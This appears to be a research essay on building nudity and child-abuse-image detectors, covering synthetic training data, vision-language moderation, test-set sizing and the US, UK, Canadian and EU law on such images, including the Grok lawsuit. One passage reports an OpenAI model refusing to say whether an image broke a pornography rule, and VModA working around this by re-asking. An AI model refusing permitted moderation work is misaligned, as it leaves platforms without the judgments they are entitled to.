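| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

None of the 13 generators came close to real photographs as a source of training data. The best of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was also the oldest, so generators that make more attractive pictures don't necessarily make better training data. This is probably because synthetic pictures of different things are too easy to tell apart. A network trained only on tidy, typical examples has trouble with messier real photographs.

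The right-hand column should worry developers most. Someone who trained a classifier on Qwen's pictures and tested it on more of them would see a score of 97.9% and might think the classifier was almost perfect, although it got nine out of ten real photographs wrong.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* also reports that, for marking which parts of a picture an object fills, training on Stable Diffusion 1.5's output scored slightly higher than training on real photographs (49.3 against 47.6). The loss from using synthetic images therefore depends on the task. It might be smaller for detecting nudity, which involves far fewer categories than sorting objects, but developers would have to measure it to know.

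Synthetic pictures that copy the content of real photographs still differ from them. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes synthetic versions of 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears. A neural network could tell the real pictures from the synthetic ones with very high confidence, even where people would struggle. The researchers also built a classifier that was right about synthetic pictures and deliberately wrong about real ones. They say such a classifier would almost certainly never arise in normal training, but no test that used only synthetic pictures could have exposed it.

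Mixing real and synthetic images is more promising. *Data Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much a set of synthetic images differs from real ones, then using the result to estimate what share of real images a developer must add to reach a target accuracy. A data trust could use this estimate to combine a few thousand consented photographs with synthetic images that cover rare postures or lighting. It would need far fewer contributors than a collection the size of NudeNet.

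### General models with written rules

A vision-language model is a general AI model that can answer questions about a picture. A platform can give it a written rule, such as "no exposed genitals, except in medical or educational pictures", and ask whether an upload breaks it. This requires no new nudity dataset. The platform can also change its policy by editing a sentence, whereas updating a conventional classifier might require relabelling thousands of pictures.

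In 2024, *Advancing Content Moderation* compared several of these general models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with older detection methods and found that the general models were more accurate, with fewer false positives and false negatives. A year later, Bao and colleagues reported that their system, VModA, improved accuracy by up to 54.3% over existing tools. That is the best result across five categories of unwanted image, so the gain for nudity alone may be much smaller.

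VModA first sharpens the picture, zooms in on the parts that contain people or objects, and extracts any text. A vision-language model then checks all of this against the written rules. If it finds no violation, the model describes the picture three times, covering the objects, the scene and any implied meaning, and a language model checks those descriptions too.

Checking this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. The second check runs only on pictures that pass the first, but on an ordinary social network nearly every upload would pass. A large platform would probably use a small classifier for most pictures and save the general model for doubtful ones. It could also use the general model to label pictures for training a smaller classifier, so people would have to view fewer of them.

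General models also sometimes refuse to judge an image. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an OpenAI model was asked whether a picture broke a rule against pornography, and its response was that its ethical guidelines prevented it from answering yes or no. Their system works around this by repeating the question and combining the answers. For suspected child abuse material, the provider's rules may be the obstacle, as they are with OpenAI's general moderation model.

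More recent results suggest that these models still differ a good deal in what they flag as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four automatic safety checkers, three of them based on general models, on 1.5 million real photographs from the web. LlavaGuard flagged about 14,000 as unsafe, and LlamaGuard-3 flagged about 51,000. "Unsafe" covers more than nudity, and nobody checked the flags by hand, so we can't tell which was more accurate.

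The same experiment gives a reason to suspect that general models, too, were trained on scraped nudes. In it, 6.1% of the photographs were flagged by at least one of the four checkers, although the dataset's own scores had rated none of them as likely to be unsuitable. Many of those flags may be wrong or concern something other than sex. But general models are trained on enormous numbers of web pictures, and filters that rely on such scores are unlikely to have caught every nude.

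Using a general model is therefore morally much the same as using a pretrained nudity classifier. For a team that only needs to screen for ordinary adult nudity, trying an existing model with carefully written rules is far easier to defend than scraping a new dataset.

### What still needs real pictures

Whichever alternative a developer chooses, someone has to test how well the detector works on real photographs. Synthetic test sets can't establish this, as the 97.9% result shows. Old nudity datasets lack consent, and their labels are often unreliable. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or debatable labels in five popular test sets for unwanted images, and the maintainers of two have so far confirmed corrections.

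Testing needs far fewer pictures than training, though. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of nude pictures. With a random sample of 2,000, a tester can measure that recall to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20:

*1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.01*

If the 2,000 pictures covered ten groups of people equally, the margin of error for each group would be about three percentage points. That is wide, but a gap as large as the one OpenAI found for images of Black children would still be easy to detect. A data trust might recruit enough people for 2,000 pictures even if it could never collect 700,000. It should probably start with a test set, and outside developers could send in their classifiers to be tested on it.

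The calculation depends on the sample resembling the pictures a platform receives, and volunteers' pictures won't match those perfectly. A platform could check for a mismatch by running the same classifier on images it already holds and comparing the results. Testing for adult nudity therefore requires real pictures, but not newly scraped ones.

For child abuse material, developers can test only part of a detector on lawful images. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) offers a public test for programs that detect children, including children whose bodies are only partly visible. But a program that recognises children in ordinary scenes can still miss them in abuse images. Kale and colleagues say that no standard test sets of abuse material exist, because the law restricts access to it. Rolan and Lewis, who set out to train a detector without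 any such material, still think it highly likely that police will need real abuse images to test and certify the finished tool.

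## Who decides whether such a dataset may be built, and under what rules?

No authority licenses nudity datasets. A developer must follow several separate sets of rules, most of which lawmakers and universities wrote to govern other groups, such as abusers, online platforms or medical researchers. A project can satisfy most of these rules without anyone considering the people in the pictures.

Suppose a university group plans to scrape 100,000 nude photographs from public websites, have students label them, train a classifier and share the dataset with other laboratories. The plan would raise questions under criminal law, data protection law and intimate-image law. Someone in the pictures might sue, and the university's ethics board or the conference reviewing the work could object. Several of these laws are changing quickly, so the group should check the current text before relying on any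 exception.

### Who may possess child abuse images?

The group doesn't want CSAM, but the audit of NudeNet shows that it could easily collect some by accident.

In the United States, federal law prohibits knowingly possessing CSAM and has no general exemption for research. The relevant chapter of the U.S. Code (2022) has sections that limit the liability of online providers and of NCMEC, but none for researchers. The law allows a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, so a group that found hundreds of abuse images in its dataset could not use that defence.

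Because the offence requires knowledge, researchers who downloaded NudeNet believing it showed only adults probably committed no federal crime. But this creates a bad incentive, because a group is legally safest if it never looks for abuse images in its dataset and faces a serious legal problem as soon as it finds some.

In England and Wales, a person charged with possessing such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason. *Atkins v DPP*, a High Court case from 2000, involved a university lecturer who said his images were for research. The court contrasted people who only pretend to do research with "a genuine researcher with no alternative". That test is hard to meet for anyone who could have used a pretrained classifier or worked with a custodian. Downloading an image is riskier still, because English courts treat it as "making" a copy, and the defence for making one is narrower.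 It mainly covers copies needed to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

Canada's Criminal Code, as written, is more permissive. It protects acts that have a legitimate purpose related to science, among other fields, as long as they pose no undue risk of harm to people under 18. A secure project run with a child-protection body might meet both conditions, but posting the images online for other researchers would almost certainly pose an undue risk.

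| Jurisdiction | Main protection for detection work | Main difficulty for a university group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limited liability for platforms, NCMEC and its contractors | Independent researchers get no similar protection |
| England and Wales | A "legitimate reason" for possession | The defence for downloading is narrower |
| Canada | A legitimate scientific purpose without undue risk to children | The group must show that the risk is acceptable |

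A court considers the English and Canadian defences only after someone has been charged, so few universities would let a doctoral student rely on them.

Advance permission would be much safer. In November 2025 the British government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill so that it could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. That would remove, in Britain, the obstacle OpenAI has complained about in America. But the proposal covered testing image generators, and would not let a university collect abuse images and train a classifier on them.

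OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that US states create a safe harbour for good-faith work against child exploitation, including detection, safety research and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The safe harbour would not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. The paper also asks for federal protection for red-teaming with images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice.

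This change would benefit OpenAI, but also smaller developers who can't risk guessing what a prosecutor will tolerate. Deciding what counts as good faith would be difficult. NudeNet's developers may well have meant no harm, but their dataset spread abuse images for six years. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it required developers to register a project in advance and check its images against a fingerprint list.

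Developers can't avoid these laws by generating artificial abuse images for testing. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count by the campaign group Enough Abuse that OpenAI cites.

### How long may American platforms keep reported images?

A platform that reports CSAM to NCMEC already has the images, so it might seem able to train a classifier more easily than a university. The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, extended the period for which platforms must preserve reported material from 90 days to one year. Platforms may also choose to keep it longer, with no fixed limit, to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread.

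A platform could reasonably argue that training a classifier serves that purpose, but the Act permits platforms to preserve the material and does not mention training. Similarly, the U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects platforms from lawsuits and prosecution for claims that arise from their reporting or preservation responsibilities. A company that trains on the images therefore relies on its lawyers' reading of "preservation", and a cautious one might not take the risk.

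The open-ended extension should worry survivors who want the images destroyed. A platform could keep a picture for ten years to improve its classifier and say it was preventing exploitation the whole time, and the Act doesn't require it to ask the person in the picture.

PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the reporting law, explains that police may not return images of apparent CSAM to providers, so a platform that has deleted its copies can't get them back that way. It also notes that providers have no duty to monitor their users or scan for abuse. A website that hosts datasets can therefore avoid having anything to report by not checking them for abuse.

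The Act is stricter with vendors that NCMEC hires to support its handling of reports. A vendor that stores or transfers the images must:

- follow the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency
- minimise the number of employees who may be able to see the images
- use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent standard
- undergo an independent security audit every year
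- promptly fix the problems that the audit finds

In return, the vendor gets protection from lawsuits and criminal charges unless it is negligent. NCMEC must have contracted and designated the vendor for this work, so a classifier developer who merely offers to help is not covered.

All five rules also work for material other than CSAM. A university that holds nude photographs of adults could adopt them without waiting for a new law.

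### What does European data protection law require?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably has the most detailed rules on pictures of adults. It puts data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation in a special category, along with data about health and religion, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. A photograph of a sexual act almost certainly falls into this category. A plain nude is less clearly covered, although the EU's highest court has read the category broadly.

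One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It might apply to a nude selfie that someone posts for anyone to see, but it can't apply to a leaked or hidden-camera photograph, because somebody else made that public. A scraper that collects both kinds usually can't tell them apart, so a developer would struggle to show that the exception covers the whole dataset.

Another exception covers scientific research, but the research must have a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and include specific safeguards. What a group may do therefore depends partly on its country. Researchers must also use no more personal data than they need and remove identifying details where they can, which is difficult with a photograph of someone's face and body.

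The research rules weaken the position of the people shown. Researchers normally have to inform people whose data they obtained elsewhere, but they can skip this if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. They must then protect people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing information about the project. They can also refuse to delete someone's data if deletion would seriously impair the research. A woman might therefore never learn that her picture is in a dataset, and if she did, she might be unable to have it removed.

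Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, so a dataset may be lawful even if the paper describing it never mentions consent. But a European group collecting thousands of nude photographs should at least be able to name its legal ground, identify an exception for sensitive data and produce a written risk assessment, and an editor could ask for all three.

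The GDPR's limited reach is a bigger weakness. The regulation mainly covers organisations established in the EU, or those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. An American university that scrapes Europeans' pictures once may not be covered. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amendments that would make it easier to develop AI with personal data.

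### Do intimate-image laws cover researchers?

These laws target ex-partners, blackmailers and the websites that help them. Whether the laws also cover a researcher depends largely on how they define sharing.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image of an identifiable person online. For real photographs of adults, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the publication caused harm or was meant to. The Act doesn't cover what a person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, so it excludes most commercial pornography. It also exempts reasonable, good-faith disclosures with a legitimate scientific purpose.

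That exception would probably protect a group that sends its dataset to another laboratory under strict conditions. Posting nude photographs for anyone to download would be harder to defend as reasonable. The offence does not cover collecting the pictures or training on them, because neither is publication.

The Act also requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A site that hosts datasets might count as a platform if it mainly carries material that users upload. But the person has to identify the image, which may be one file among 700,000 in a compressed archive that search engines can't index.

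An older, less well-known federal law may matter more to researchers. Since 2022, people have been able to sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent, for $150,000 or their actual losses. Disclosure includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so a private transfer between laboratories could qualify. The person suing must show that whoever disclosed the image knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded the question. A group that scraped its pictures and never asked about consent would be vulnerable on this point. The law has exceptions for medical education, matters of public interest and most commercial pornography, but no general exception for science.

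In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, makes it an offence to share an intimate photograph without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that they consent. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person sharing it meant to cause distress. Sharing includes showing the photograph to someone, so the offence could cover a project leader who gives leaked photographs to student labellers.

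Two limits in the law there help researchers. Reasonable excuse is a defence to the basic offence, and a court might accept research as such an excuse. The law also exempts pictures that were already public with the person's consent, or that the sharer reasonably believes were. This exemption would cover most commercial films and many selfies, but not the hidden-camera pictures that some researchers have deliberately collected, because nobody could reasonably believe that the people in them had agreed to publication.

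### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

A court may soon have to consider what an AI company owes to people whose abuse images end up in its training data. On August 26, 2026, a woman known as Jane Doe 1 sued xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, in a federal court in California. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train deepfake capabilities* (2026) reports that the proposed class action covers thousands of people. Doe's abuser began recording her when she was of preschool age, and the recordings have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on such material and that Grok has generated new abuse images of her.

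The training allegation relies partly on xAI's policies. According to the complaint, xAI treats anything posted publicly on X as training material, so abuse images posted there were probably used. The complaint makes the same point about Grok's own output, which could mean that xAI trained Grok on abuse images that Grok had made. But the policies don't prove that xAI used any particular image, since the company might have filtered it out. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* quotes a conditional passage from the complaint, which begins "If such material entered training". Doe's lawyer went further in a press release, accusing xAI of "knowingly training its models" on the images.

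There is also more direct evidence that xAI trained on the images, though it has another possible explanation. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated material showing Doe. The suit also alleges that well-known fingerprints of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok, which would connect Grok's output to the old recordings. However, Grok can alter pictures that users supply, so somebody could have given it one of the recordings. That would be a terrible failure of its safeguards, but it wouldn't show that xAI had trained on the picture. The company's training records and user logs might show whether it did.

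xAI does not appear to have answered the training allegation in public. It didn't reply to CyberScoop, and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. In January its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but he was talking about what Grok produces, and the lawsuit came seven months later.

The company made a longer statement in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's output. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed users for deliberately getting around the safeguards. The spokesperson also said that classifiers screen every prompt and check every image afterwards. The statement does not cover Grok's training data.

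Doe is suing xAI under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. If a thousand people each proved one violation, xAI would owe at least $150 million. Even a small fraction of that liability would give a university a much stronger reason to check its data than any ethics code does. But the underlying offences generally require knowledge, so a team that never checked its dataset might escape civil liability as well.

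A claim against the maker of a nudity classifier would also be narrower. Doe argues that deleting individual pictures doesn't end the harm while Grok can still produce more. A classifier can't produce images, so someone suing its developer would have to rely on what the developer did with the original images, such as copying them or passing them on. Doe also wants the court to order the destruction of illegal material that xAI holds. That remedy would work well for a dataset, though it wouldn't reach copies that other people had already downloaded.

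### Why do ethics boards often exempt public pictures?

University ethics boards review risky research before it starts and can stop a bad proposal, but in the United States, research using scraped pictures can fall outside the definition of research on people. The federal Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person with whom the researcher interacts or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Scraping involves no interaction, so if the board regards pictures on open websites as public, it may conclude that the research has no human subjects.

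Even if the board decides that the pictures are private and identifiable, the rules exempt some research on existing, publicly available information. That exemption makes sense for court records or old newspapers, but very little sense for a leaked intimate photograph. The Common Rule mainly governs research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so a company that pays for its own dataset may never need a board's approval.

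Canada's national research policy has a better test: it exempts publicly accessible information from ethics review only if the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy, or if the law already protects the information appropriately. A board that applied this test carefully would have good reason to review a scraped nudity dataset. Yet the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that at least one research group from Canadian institutions had used NudeNet. A board can easily trust a dataset because of its reputation, as the researchers who downloaded it did.

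Prabhu and Birhane hoped in 2020 that their findings would lead to mandatory ethics boards for building large image datasets. After examining NudeNet, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection made four recommendations:

1. People who distribute or use training datasets should take steps to keep out child abuse material.
2. Distributors of datasets and models should let users report abusive or illegal content.
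3. Ethics boards should examine AI proposals closely, ask where the data come from, and require reasonable steps to ensure that datasets contain no child abuse material and don't violate children's privacy.
4. Governments should pass laws on the ethical development and use of AI.

The third recommendation is the most useful for a new project, because a board can act before anyone has collected a picture. The board can't inspect 100,000 images, but it can refuse approval until the group lists its sources and arranges a fingerprint check. The recommendation's main gap is that it doesn't cover adults. A dataset could pass every check for children and still consist largely of nonconsensual images of adult women, so boards should also ask what the people in the images agreed to. The fourth recommendation is too general for a legislator to draft a law from.

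### What conferences and publishers can do

A conference can refuse to publish a paper, which gives it power over researchers whose ethics board never reviewed the project. Many conferences have codes of conduct. Under the code of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, people who build datasets of real people should seek explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. Anyone who scrapes images can easily give an explanation, since they can nearly always say truthfully that they could not identify the people shown.

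In their 2024 workshop talk, McDonald and colleagues offered five guidelines for researchers and conferences:

1. Acknowledge the potential for harm, and state that the data are sensitive.
2. Print no examples. If readers need to see something, use an illustration or a written description.
3. Don't redistribute the dataset.
4. Establish and disclose how the team stores the images, who can see them and when it will delete them.
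5. Consider whether the work is necessary at all.

Reviewers could enforce the second and third in minutes by reading the paper and following its links. The fourth depends on researchers telling the truth, though a university could at least hold them to a written promise. The first is the weakest, because a team can satisfy it by adding a sentence about sensitivity and changing nothing else.

The most important question is whether the dataset is necessary, but conference reviewers ask it too late. By the time they receive a paper, the researchers have collected the pictures and the labellers have seen them. Funders and ethics boards could ask before collection starts. None of the five guidelines requires consent.

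A study can withhold its images and still be open to checking. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan, withholds its pictures because releasing them would further harm the people shown and might break privacy laws. The researchers promise to release their code and offer other researchers anonymised metadata and summary statistics on request. This follows the third guideline well, although the team still had to collect nonconsensual images of real people for its analysis.

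New rules for submissions don't affect papers already in print. Cintaqia and colleagues began notifying publishers and the websites that host the datasets, and wanted research repositories to remove the uncensored nudes and known abuse images. Neither IEEE nor ACM appears to have announced what it did in response. Withdrawing every affected paper would be slow and contentious, but a publisher could black out the pictures and leave the text and results unchanged.
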